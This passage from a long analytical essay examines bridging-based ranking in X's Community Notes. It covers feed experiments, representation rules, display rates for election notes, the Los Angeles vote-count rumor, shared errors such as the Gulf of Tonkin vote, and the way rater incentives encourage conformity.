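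Changing the frame is also riskier than changing adjectives, because it can alter the claim. "Police cut leaves violent crime unchanged" and "City saves $20 million with no rise in violent crime" are compatible, but the first emphasizes the police cut and the second emphasizes the savings. The conservatives rated the reframed headlines as more complete, which suggests that they, at least, did not find them emptier.

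Writing notes in teams may also help. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) reports that notes teams wrote scored about 17% higher for helpfulness than notes the members had first written alone. This suggests that the team notes were better written, but not that they were more accurate.

### A field experiment on news feeds

Clyde's argument was about feeds, where blandness is a greater danger than in corrections, because a feed doesn't have to answer any particular claim. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested bridging in feeds. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove and add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' normal rankings, and everyone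 else received one of five alternative rankings.

Of the alternative rankings, Diverse Approval comes closest to bridging as defined here. It replaced posts about political or social issues with other such posts that an AI model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It therefore used predicted approval instead of actual votes. Two other rankings promoted posts with constructive qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Of the remaining two, one added posts that challenged political stereotypes and the other added news from credible outlets.

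Across all five rankings, hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the amount it had grown in two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Diverse Approval also reduced hostility, but its individual effect was not statistically significant. The two rankings with significant effects were the one that added news and the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

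The researchers found no significant change in news knowledge under any ranking, so there is no sign that bridging left people worse informed. But the test might have missed a loss, since scores didn't improve even under the ranking that added news. The researchers did not report whether the posts in people's feeds became more or less accurate.

The experiment can't show whether bridging favors harmless content such as cat videos, because Diverse Approval replaced political posts only with other political posts. A system that ranked all posts by joint approval could shift more toward harmless subjects. People under Diverse Approval spent less time on X, whereas those under the other four rankings appear to have spent more. The Diverse Approval group may have found their feeds duller, though that wouldn't necessarily mean the posts were uninformative.

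### Who goes unrepresented

A bridging rule that selects several statements can repeatedly pick from the same small area of common ground. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine Celtics and Knicks basketball fans who agree only on posts about Kadeem Allen, a minor player who had been with both teams. Bridging would fill the page with posts about Allen and push down the subjects that most fans care about.

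They also describe a case with six users, three red and three blue, and three comments to select. In one version, one red user and one blue user approve comments A, B and C. The other two red users approve only D, and the other two blue users approve only E. Comments A, B and C each have 33% support in both camps, while D has no blue support and E has no red support. A bridging rule selects A, B and C, which leaves four of the six users without a comment they approve of, whereas selecting A, D and E would have given every user at least one.

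Justified representation, a condition from social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting rules), rules out the first list. Suppose organizers choose *k* statements for *n* people. The condition requires that in every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves a selected statement. Here *n*/*k* is two, so the pair who approve D and the pair who approve E are both such groups.

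Revel and colleagues tested this condition on Remesh comments about campus protests, selecting eight comments for each of ten questions. Bridging left 15% of participants without a comment they approved of, compared with 18% for a simple count of approvals. Adding the representation condition to bridging cut that share from 15% to 4% and reduced the total bridging score by only about 6%.

They suggest that bridging may favor moderate comments over more ideological ones. But adding the condition improved representation among left-, center- and right-leaning participants, so some of the people bridging left out were not at the political extremes.

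Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared more rules on similar data. On two divisive questions about protest, bridging represented more people than a simple count of approvals but usually fewer than rules with a representation condition, especially when the rules could select only a few statements. Bridging generally covered a wider range of opinion than the simple count. It therefore represents minorities less well than rules designed to protect them, but no worse than majority rule. Both studies relied on Remesh's predictions for votes that participants had not cast, though Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a UK citizens' assembly where every vote was real.

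It is reasonable to require representation in a public consultation, where organizers want to know what different groups think. It makes much less sense for factual corrections. If a large enough group believed the moon landing was faked, a representation rule could require the system to display a note saying so.

### Acceptability as an aim in itself

Some defenders of agreement would say that acceptability is worth pursuing even if some truth is lost. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument of this type in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live, yet the same laws bind them all. Rawls concluded that citizens should settle basic questions of justice by public reason, meaning reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Someone who believes scripture contains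 the whole truth should still be able to defend a constitutional change on grounds that nonbelievers can share.

Public reason supports bridging only by analogy. Rawls asked what reasonable people could accept, while bridging counts what raters actually accept. If a camp rejects the homicide figures only because they are embarrassing, its refusal blocks the correction under bridging but would not count for Rawls. Rawls also did not apply public reason to the media, so the analogy fits a consultation that will shape a law better than it fits notes on a social network.

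In *Facing Diversity* (1990), Joseph Raz had already objected to earlier versions of Rawls's argument. Raz called the attempt to do political philosophy without claims to truth "epistemic abstinence" and argued that it fails. Anyone who recommends a theory of justice because people can agree on it, and because agreement brings stability and unity, must hold it to be true that stability and unity are valuable enough to justify the theory.

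A follower of Rawls can concede the point and still leave many other truths aside, since defending the value of agreement doesn't require deciding which religion is correct. Truth is harder to leave aside on matters of fact. X displays notes under the words "Readers added context they thought people might want to know," without claiming that the notes are true. De la Fuente and colleagues praise this wording because it leaves the judgment to the reader. But someone who wants to know whether homicides fell needs the note to be accurate, however many people on both sides found it helpful.

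## True claims that only one side accepts

The Community Notes formula uses only ratings, so when one camp approves a correction and the other rejects it, the correction can get the same score whether it is true or false. Suppose 95% of the camp that wanted the police budget cut approves the homicide correction, and 5% of the camp that opposed the cut does. In the simplified setting, the correction's note intercept is 0 and its viewpoint factor is 0.45, so the formula attributes all the difference in support to viewpoint. Now suppose that homicides actually rose, and that someone misquotes the city's figures to claim they fell. If the camps react the same way, this false correction gets the same intercept and factor.

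True claims score differently from false ones if the hostile camp responds to truth at all. In the earlier comparison with majority rule, true claims scored higher but still fell far short of X's threshold. A lower threshold, set between the two scores, would have let through only the true claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, point out that the platform therefore chooses how much polarizing content stays unresolved. It does this openly when it sets the threshold, and less visibly when it sets the penalties that determine how much support the formula attributes to viewpoint.

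### How often notes on divisive subjects appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analyzed the 1.9 million notes that contributors had written by March 2025, along with 135 million ratings. X displayed 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters rejected 2.81%, and the other 85.22% remained undecided.

They also checked which disagreements the viewpoint factor reflects in 13 countries. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, then compared these estimates with the factors of notes on the accounts' posts. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on Democratic members' posts were on the other. Across the 13 countries, given one note from each side of zero, one can tell which is which from the posters' politics about 81% of the time. In Japan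 and Brazil, the factor also reflects attitudes toward elites. Notes should therefore be least likely to win agreement from both sides when a subject divides a country along its main political line, as elections do.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
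| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The right-hand column includes the election notes, so the gap between elections and other subjects is slightly larger than it appears. By comparison, X displayed 39% of the notes that reported scams, fraud or impersonation.

Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern in the June 2026 data. X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% about COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. Their scam category is broad, since it includes notes containing words such as "fake" or "hoax."

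X seldom displays notes on posts by politically divisive accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined posts with at least one proposed note and found that X had displayed a note on 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign. These figures cover only posts that were still online at the time of collection. About a third of all posts with displayed notes were already offline, compared with 15% of posts whose notes X never displayed, so the true rates are probably higher.

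Even a note that wins agreement may appear after most people have seen the post. Half of the notes that X displayed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post, and according to ISD, most views come within the first few hours. In ISD's sample of false posts about the 2024 hurricanes, the few notes that became visible took 46 hours on average to appear.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not judge whether the hidden notes were accurate. Election notes might do badly because opponents reject sound corrections, or because partisans write more bad notes during elections.

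### Hidden notes with good evidence

Notes that cite a professional fact-check offer one way to separate these explanations. *Faster, trusted, and more useful*, by the Spanish fact-checking nonprofit Maldita.es, covers 1,175,837 notes written in 2024. Only 8.3% were visible in January 2025, compared with 12% of notes that linked to an accredited fact-checker and 15.2% of those that linked to a European one. Over 85% of the notes with fact-checkers' evidence therefore stayed hidden, and Maldita blames X for equating truth with consensus.

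In the same figures, notes citing fact-checkers do better than average under the consensus rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found this in the United States too, where 21.3% of such notes won approval. The rate was 26.9% for right-leaning writers and 17.6% for left-leaning ones. Left-leaning contributors cite fact-checkers more often, so a right-leaning writer who cites one may be offering the other side a source it already trusts.

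Maldita's 85% doesn't measure how many true corrections X suppresses. A note can link to a sound fact-check that doesn't address the post's claim. Several contributors may also cite the same fact-check on one post. If X displays one of five such notes, 80% of them stay hidden even though the post has its correction. Maldita's total also appears to include notes that defend a post, which X never displays. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, contributors marked the post as misleading in about 73% of notes. If Maldita's data had the same share, its 8.3% becomes about 11% of the notes that X could have displayed, close to the other study's 12%.

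Counting posts instead of notes avoids the problem of duplicates. The Spokesman-Review (2024) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that monitors online speech. The CCDH examined 283 posts that had at least one proposed note and contained US election claims that independent fact-checkers had identified as false or misleading. It judged that 229 had a proposed note with accurate, relevant context. X displayed notes on only 20 of those, leaving 209 (91%) without a visible correction.

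The CCDH's review of hidden notes is stronger evidence for the critics than a low display rate, because the CCDH judged whether the notes were accurate. But the CCDH is one of X's most vocal opponents, and X has sued it. The review's sample also covers only election claims, where agreement is especially hard to reach.

NewsGuard's count from October 2026 includes posts whether or not anyone had proposed a note for them. The Straits Times reports that 13 posts with false claims about the US midterms carried notes and that 93.1% of the claims went unflagged. If the percentage refers to posts, the sample contained about 188 posts. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), the posts spread 27 falsehoods, and for 23 of these, the posts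 spreading them went unflagged.

Posts that repeat the same falsehood tend to succeed or fail together, so 188 posts about 27 claims are much weaker evidence than 188 posts about different claims. The percentage also combines posts on which raters blocked a correction with posts on which nobody wrote one. Even among posts for which users had requested a note, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that contributors had proposed one on only 12.5%.

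### The Los Angeles vote count

A correction can fail even when the evidence is public and many people rate the correction, as happened with a rumor about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traces the rumor to a one-minute delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed.

On the night of 3 June, the feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, and a challenger, Nithya Raman. A minute later it added votes for a second group, which included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). But someone took a screenshot between the updates, and people on X began claiming that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes.

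The claim spread as Pratt fell from second place to third, and many took it as proof of fraud. One post got 4.6 million views. A member of Congress repeated the claim, Musk boosted accounts that made it, and it eventually reached President Trump.

Anyone could check the claim against the county's official results, which matched independent records of the count. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles under Trump, reviewed the official records and said that the claim was false and that each candidate had received votes in every update. Because the correction embarrassed his own side, his statement should have been unusually persuasive.

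DiResta downloaded X's public data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the rumor, citing sources such as the county's results page, while eight argued without proof that it was true. On one post, X's own AI drafting tool confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking what had happened to Pratt's votes, but it later corrected its draft.

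X displayed none of the 60 notes. The accurate ones had plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard, classed nearly all the notes as deadlocked rather than short of ratings.

DiResta concludes that a faction motivated to believe a falsehood can block a basic fact-check. This is an inference, because the data covered the notes and their status but not how each camp had rated them. DiResta also mentions that the raters, who are mostly people who saw the post, may not be diverse enough for the formula to find agreement. Partisan rejection seems more likely here, because the posts spread widely and the note writers had cited records that contradicted the claim outright.

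We can't tell from this case how often accurate notes get blocked. DiResta wrote about it because the corrections had failed, and the same dispute probably blocked all 51 accurate notes, so they aren't independent failures. The rule also kept the false notes off the posts. DiResta thinks bridging works very well for scams, AI-generated images and miracle cures, which have no political faction behind them.

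### A second line of disagreement

A note can appeal equally to left and right and still split raters in another way. X's model uses one viewpoint factor for each rater and note. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second, which reduced prediction error on ratings left out of training by 6%. A third factor reduced it by only another 0.3%.

Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from the middle of the second line. Notes about immigration lie near the middle, although they divide left and right more sharply than notes on any other topic. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. To test whether the line only reflected topics, they estimated raters' positions without any vaccine or Ukraine notes. Those positions still helped predict how the same people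 rated notes on both subjects. But they did not measure trust directly, and part of the second line may reflect region or language.

To see how these notes fare, they took the 20% of notes that split left and right the least and sorted them into five equal groups by distance from the middle of the second line. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the group nearest the middle and 11.7% of the group furthest away. Without the 100-rating minimum, the share published fell from 45.8% to 2.7%, partly because notes further out get fewer ratings.

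Suppose half of each party's supporters trust health agencies. A vaccine note that quotes an agency gets approval from 90% of those who trust the agency and 20% of those who don't, regardless of party, so 55% of each party approves. A model with only a party line gives the note a viewpoint factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.05, the same as for a badly written note that 55% of every group likes. Adding a line for trust gives the vaccine note a second factor of 0.35, which records the split, but its intercept is still 0.05.

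The second line would therefore explain the note's low score without raising it. The real notes also have low intercepts in both models, so adding a second factor while keeping X's current rule would not get them published. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of these notes may deserve their low scores because they are less helpful, and leave open whether X should display them.

X could make the rule stricter by requiring agreement across both lines, so that a vaccine note would have to satisfy both parties as well as people who trust institutions and people who don't. A more permissive rule could accept agreement between the parties among people with similar levels of trust. The vaccine note in the example would then pass, because 90% of people who trust health agencies in each party approve of it. But a false note claiming that the vaccine kills most recipients would also pass if people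 in both parties who distrust the agencies liked it. The permissive rule would therefore publish some true notes that only one side accepts, along with some false ones.

### Notes that lose agreement after display

Displaying a note can itself weaken the agreement that got it displayed. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential users. They also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning users than from posts by right-leaning users.

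Once X displayed a note, the number of ratings rose sharply. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's gave it more support, while people with opposing records gave it more negative ratings. Chuai and colleagues estimate that this polarization, particularly opponents' negative ratings, contributed substantially to the notes' disappearance.

Extra support from the friendly camp often can't make up for lost support in the hostile camp, because the friendly camp's approval is already close to 100%. Suppose a note has 95% approval in the friendly camp and 87% in the hostile camp when it appears, which gives it an intercept of 0.41. If approval then rises to 100% in the friendly camp and falls to 70% in the hostile camp, the intercept drops to 0.35 and the note disappears.

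Some notes would disappear even without a political backlash. Some barely pass early on because they were lucky in who rated them first, and later ratings tend to lower their scores. A larger audience may also find mistakes that the first raters missed. The 30.2% therefore measures how unstable agreement is, and the share of accurate corrections that X loses this way could be smaller or larger.

### What can be inferred from a missing note

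Most hidden notes are undecided, and disagreement is only one reason. X publishes only 7.76% of Greek notes, which have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate of 10.85%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from a lack of raters. Recruiting more Greek speakers could fix that without changing the rule.

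Other notes stay hidden because they are wrong. CJR describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a large crowd in Boston to 2017. The footage was from a recent protest. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that is no longer on his account.

The number of true corrections that X leaves hidden depends heavily on what share of the hidden notes are accurate. The table is based on the assumptions that X displays 12% of notes and that 95% of those are accurate. The 95% figure is in line with the more favorable findings on displayed notes.

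| Share of hidden notes that are accurate | Coverage: share of accurate notes that X displays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 10% | 56% |

A display rate of 12% is thus compatible with very low coverage or with coverage above half. The CCDH's sample implies coverage of about 9% for election posts that had an accurate note available. In Wack and Warren's 2026 data, which covered many topics, X displayed a note on 27.5% of the posts that Grok classified as false and that had at least one written note. The two samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but both suggest that X leaves most false posts uncorrected even when contributors try to correct them.

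Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues that found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings look more accurate. Readers on X may similarly assume that a post without a note has passed some kind of check.

A missing note is almost no evidence that a post is true. Wack and Warren found notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. At those rates, a reader who thinks a post has a 50% chance of being false, and then sees that it has no note, should lower that estimate only to 49%. If the reader wrongly believed that X puts notes on 80% of false posts, they would lower it to 17%.

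### Whether withholding contested notes preserves trust

Supporters of a strict rule accept low coverage because they think the rule makes the displayed notes more credible. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, attributes the notes' effectiveness to their quality, according to Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*. He pointed to research in which posts with notes were 60% less likely to be shared and authors deleted their posts 80% more often. DiResta also thinks crowdsourced corrections can have a legitimacy that professional fact-checks lack among people who distrust institutions.

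These benefits come from notes that passed the current rule, so they don't show what would happen if X displayed more contested ones. ISD suggests that trust would fall, but this is untested, and the fall would have to be large to outweigh the gain in coverage. Suppose each note now corrects 20% of the misinformed readers who see it. If X displayed twice as many notes to similar audiences, it would correct more people overall as long as the average success rate stayed above 10%. This calculation leaves out the harm from any additional false notes, which could be a better reason for a strict rule than the loss of trust.

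Withholding notes may reduce trust too. In Los Angeles, displaying a correction might have angered people who believed the rumor. Without one, readers with no firm opinion saw an accusation of fraud with no reply, and people who knew the claim was false had a new reason to doubt that Community Notes works. Any study of trust would need to include all three groups.

Maldita wants notes with good sources and expert knowledge to take priority over notes that win consensus. Someone would then have to decide which sources and experts to trust, and a camp that distrusts those choices could reject the whole system. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think professional fact-checking could complement Community Notes, and DiResta supports using both.

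That combination makes the most sense for claims that a public record can settle. A fact-checker could have compared the Los Angeles rumor with the county's results and labeled the posts without waiting for agreement. DiResta thinks X would probably have labeled them in 2020 or 2022, though many people dismissed the labels of that period as biased. A label would have given undecided readers the facts, even if it failed to persuade people who already believed the county had rigged the count.

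## When both sides are wrong

Bridging can stop a false claim only if at least one camp rejects it. If both camps hold the same false belief, neither has a reason to object. Some people may still recognize that it is false, but how much their objections count depends on whether they form a camp of their own.

Suppose 100 people rate a false correction. Ninety approve it, and ten object because they have found the mistake. In the simplified setting, the note intercept depends entirely on where the ten belong:

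| Who the ten objectors are | Approval in each camp | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| A whole camp of 10, facing a camp of 90 | 100% and 0% | 0.00 |
| 7 members of a camp of 70 and 3 members of a camp of 30 | 90% and 90% | 0.40 |

The same ten objections keep the note below X's threshold for display in the first case but not in the second. A minority faction can therefore block a note, but scattered dissenters can't, because the formula treats objections that don't follow the line of disagreement as noise. If the same ten people dissented together on hundreds of notes, a model with more viewpoint factors might identify them as a camp, but people who happen to spot a single mistake don't form one.

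X's high threshold still gives some protection to dissenters scattered across both camps. A note stays hidden if slightly more than 10% of each camp objects, whereas a simple majority rule would display it until half of all raters objected.

### How a shared error reverses the evidence

Suppose the available evidence on some claims misleads everyone, so that each camp accepts a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.8. If the camps decide independently, both accept 4% of the true claims (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% of the false ones (0.8 × 0.8). Joint approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1/16 and lowers a 50% belief in a claim to about 6%. One camp's approval alone would lower it only to 20%, so the second camp's approval is further evidence against the claim.

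Shared errors usually have a common cause, so the camps' verdicts are unlikely to be independent. If the camps always reached the same verdict, the likelihood ratio of joint approval would be 1/4. Whatever the correlation, the ratio is at most 1/3, because the camps jointly accept at most 20% of the true claims and at least 60% of the false ones.

An observer who knew that a claim belonged to this group could believe the opposite of what the camps agreed on. Normally nobody knows this, so the table mixes misleading claims with ordinary ones, for which the camps behave like the friendly and hostile camps in the earlier example.

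| Share of claims on which the evidence misleads both camps | Likelihood ratio of joint approval | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3 | 91% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 35% | 1.0 | 50% |

Even a few misleading claims can account for much of the falsehood that wins joint approval, because bridging is so good at stopping other false claims. If true and false claims are equally common and 5% of claims are misleading, shared errors make up about half of the false claims that both sides approve.

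Majority rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one camp is large enough to decide every vote, and the misleading group contains 100 true and 100 false claims. Majority rule approves 20 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones, while bridging approves 4 true claims and 64 false ones. Majority rule therefore has better precision (20% against 6%) and coverage, but bridging approves fewer false claims. If the camps always reach the same verdict, the two rules give identical results.

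### Where shared errors come from

Rival camps can make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty evidence, such as a city's homicide figures that contain an error. They can also hold the same false belief because both benefit from it.

A third reason both sides can be wrong is control over information. If a censoring state hides most of the deaths in an epidemic, supporters and opponents of a lockdown will both underestimate the danger. They may read different newspapers, but every newspaper prints the official number, so their agreement is no more reliable than the official who supplied that number.

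### The Gulf of Tonkin resolution

All three sources contributed to a nearly unanimous vote in the US Congress in August 1964. North Vietnamese torpedo boats did attack the destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August. Two nights later, in stormy weather, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2008), the ships reported more than 20 torpedo attacks and fired more than 370 shells. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew low above them for over 90 minutes, saw no enemy boats. Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, cabled that many of the reports looked doubtful and that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them. He said his superiors should order a complete evaluation before doing anything else.

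Herrick's cable reached Washington about ten hours before President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes on television. In a later message, he was certain that the original ambush had been genuine but could not even estimate the number of boats. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara relied heavily on an intercepted North Vietnamese message that described a battle and the loss of two comrades, but that message referred to the fight on 2 August.

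Johnson asked Congress for a resolution supporting "all necessary measures" against further attacks. Its text, in the National Archives' *Tonkin Gulf Resolution (1964)*, states as fact that North Vietnamese vessels had "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" US ships. The Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) describes a committee hearing that lasted little more than an hour and a half and ended in a 14–1 vote in favor. On 7 August the House passed the resolution 416–0 after 40 minutes, and the Senate passed it 88–2. Both senators who voted against it were Democrats, so no Republican in either chamber opposed it. In the simplified setting, the House vote would have produced a note intercept of 0.50, the highest possible.

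Even the two dissenters may not have seen through the false premise. After a tip from a Pentagon officer, Wayne Morse asked whether US-supported covert raids had provoked North Vietnam, and McNamara said no. In his speech, Ernest Gruening treated the attack as real and blamed it on American policy (Vassar College, *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964*).

The parties were competing for the presidency that autumn, but both had reasons to support a forceful response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* says Johnson wanted to keep his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, from calling him soft on communism. Goldwater was a hawk and endorsed the strikes.

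Both parties also depended on the same reports. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok's study for the National Security Agency (NSA), found that the agency had left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of its reports. The full set showed that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. Hanyok saw no conspiracy among the NSA staff and thought they were trying to support the Navy's account. The U.S. Naval Institute accuses McNamara of deliberately misleading Congress. The administration did not tell Congress about Herrick's doubts, so the 504 votes in favor rested largely on a single chain of reports.

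The truth came out slowly. Herrick and Stockdale had doubts that same night, and Johnson remarked within days that the sailors had been shooting at flying fish. McNamara still told a Senate committee in 1968 that the intelligence was "unimpeachable." The committee released his testimony but never published a final report, according to the U.S. State Department's *79. Editorial Note*. The first major critical book appeared in 1969, and Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971. Hanyok's study ran in a classified journal in 2001, and the NSA released it in November 2005, 41 years after the vote.

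Majority rule would not have done better, since the resolution passed by majority vote and polls found that 85% of the public supported Johnson's response. Even a rule requiring a unanimous vote would have let it through the House. Sharing Herrick's cable, or waiting for the evaluation he asked for, would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

But members were voting on a policy, and a senator could have thought the real attack of 2 August justified it. So the vote is less direct evidence of what members believed about 4 August than ratings of a factual note would be.

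### A correct dissenter in medicine

Miller used the medical consensus that excess acid caused peptic ulcers as an example of agreement without knowledge. It was also an error that rival groups shared. Physicians prescribed drugs to reduce stomach acid, while surgeons cut the nerves that stimulate it. They could argue about which treatment was better while agreeing about the cause, so a panel that required approval from both would have endorsed the acid theory.

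In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of stomach tissue. He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, then found the bacteria in most of their ulcer patients. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them, and his stomach became inflamed. In later trials, ulcers were much less likely to return after antibiotics eliminated the bacteria. A US government panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

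A majority vote of specialists in 1984 would almost certainly have gone against Marshall and Warren too. The specialists had some reason for caution, because Marshall's experiment on himself showed that the bacteria could inflame a stomach but not that they caused ulcers. Further experiments changed the consensus, and no method of counting existing opinions could have replaced them.

Famous cases like this one also make dissenters look more reliable than they are, since people remember the few who turned out to be right. If 5 of every 100 claims that contradict both camps are true, accepting them all would mean publishing 95 false claims along with the 5 true ones.

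### How much weight a lone dissenter deserves

A dissenter can deserve more weight than the majority even when there is no shared error and everyone is equally competent. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, imagines fishermen who want to know whether there are sharks around their island. On any given day there is a 10% chance of sharks, and three lookouts watch from three hills. If there are sharks, each lookout independently has a 5% chance of spotting a fin. If there are none, nobody sees a fin.

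Suppose one of three lookouts sees a fin and the other two see nothing. The fin proves that there are sharks, even though a majority vote would conclude that there are none. The lookouts miss sharks so often that seeing nothing is only weak evidence that there are none. Even if all three had seen nothing, the probability of sharks would have dropped only from 10% to 8.7%.

Even if each lookout mistook a wave for a fin on one shark-free day in a thousand, one sighting against two reports of nothing would raise the probability of a shark from 10% to 83%. Lahno proves more generally that whenever one verdict is stronger evidence than its opposite, a large enough group can split so narrowly that the minority's evidence outweighs the majority's. The number of votes that should settle a question therefore depends on the kind of claim and on how plausible it was beforehand.

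A Community Notes rater who opens the linked source and finds a misquotation has evidence that other raters may lack. Raters who noticed nothing wrong may never have opened the link, so their approvals are weak evidence that the quotation is accurate. Neither a vote count nor the note intercept takes this into account. The objection is most useful if the rater can point to the misquoted line, because anyone can then check it.

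Sartwell (2015) argues in *Anti-Social Epistemology* that dissent itself can make a person more credible. Suppose a factual question divides people along party lines, although neither party has better access to the evidence. Loyalty probably explains many of their beliefs, but it can't explain the belief of someone who breaks with their own party. Sartwell accepts that some dissenters are merely contrary, and that the argument doesn't discredit a group whose view overwhelming evidence supports.

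This argument supports a person who crosses party lines more than one who disagrees with both parties. When the parties agree, there is no partisan split to arouse suspicion, so an observer would have to compare larger groups, such as nations. In 1964, for example, North Vietnamese naval crews were among those who knew that no second attack had taken place, but they had no part in the congressional vote.

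### Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome

Consensus-based auditing gives dissenters a reason to hide what they think. In September 2022 Twitter began tying permission to write notes to Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed raters' viewpoints from the public data and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

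The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Viewpoint also became a weaker predictor of ratings. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between a rating and how well the rater's viewpoint matched the note's dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

The share of newly noted posts that were on controversial topics, such as national politics, also fell by 3.4 percentage points. Among established contributors, those on the minority side reduced the share of their ratings given to controversial notes by 7.5 points relative to the others. They did not rate significantly fewer notes overall, which suggests that they moved to safer subjects.

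Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these changes as strategic conformity. In their model, each rating is a weighted average of the contributor's private opinion and the outcome the contributor expects. The expected outcome gets more weight on controversial notes.

Conformity of this kind could cause a false note to be shown publicly when most raters believe it. Suppose 30% of each camp can see that a popular note is false. If they all say so, approval is 70% in each camp, the intercept is 0.20 in the simplified setting, and the note stays hidden. If two-thirds of those who see the error approve the note to protect their scores, approval rises to 90% and the intercept reaches 0.40.

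The many new raters who joined during this period could also explain the findings. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the minority-side share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among established contributors over the following months, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among newcomers, so recruitment alone is an unlikely cause. However, the model places each rater relative to all the others, so an influx of newcomers can shift an established rater's position even if that person's behavior stays the same.

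At about the same time, Twitter also relaxed the definition of a helpful note and began showing notes to all US users, and Elon Musk bought the company in October. After the change, the share of newly noted posts whose first note won approval rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics, but it rose further on other topics, from 6.2% to 19.9%. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their topic comparisons descriptive and do not claim that they identify the cause.

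The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings might be an improvement. Bertani and colleagues found that the two clusters of raters were already becoming less distinct in the months before Rating Impact. Raters will rely less on viewpoint whether they are copying the expected outcome or have become fairer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the ratings became more accurate, and neither study measured accuracy.

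### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't reward agreement with the outcome. The system first fits the usual formula and calculates each rating's residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. It then averages each rater's squared residuals and fits the formula again, weighting each rater by 1 divided by that average. A rater whose residuals are typically 0.1 has an average squared residual of 0.01 and therefore a weight of 100, while one whose residuals are typically 0.5 has a weight of 4.

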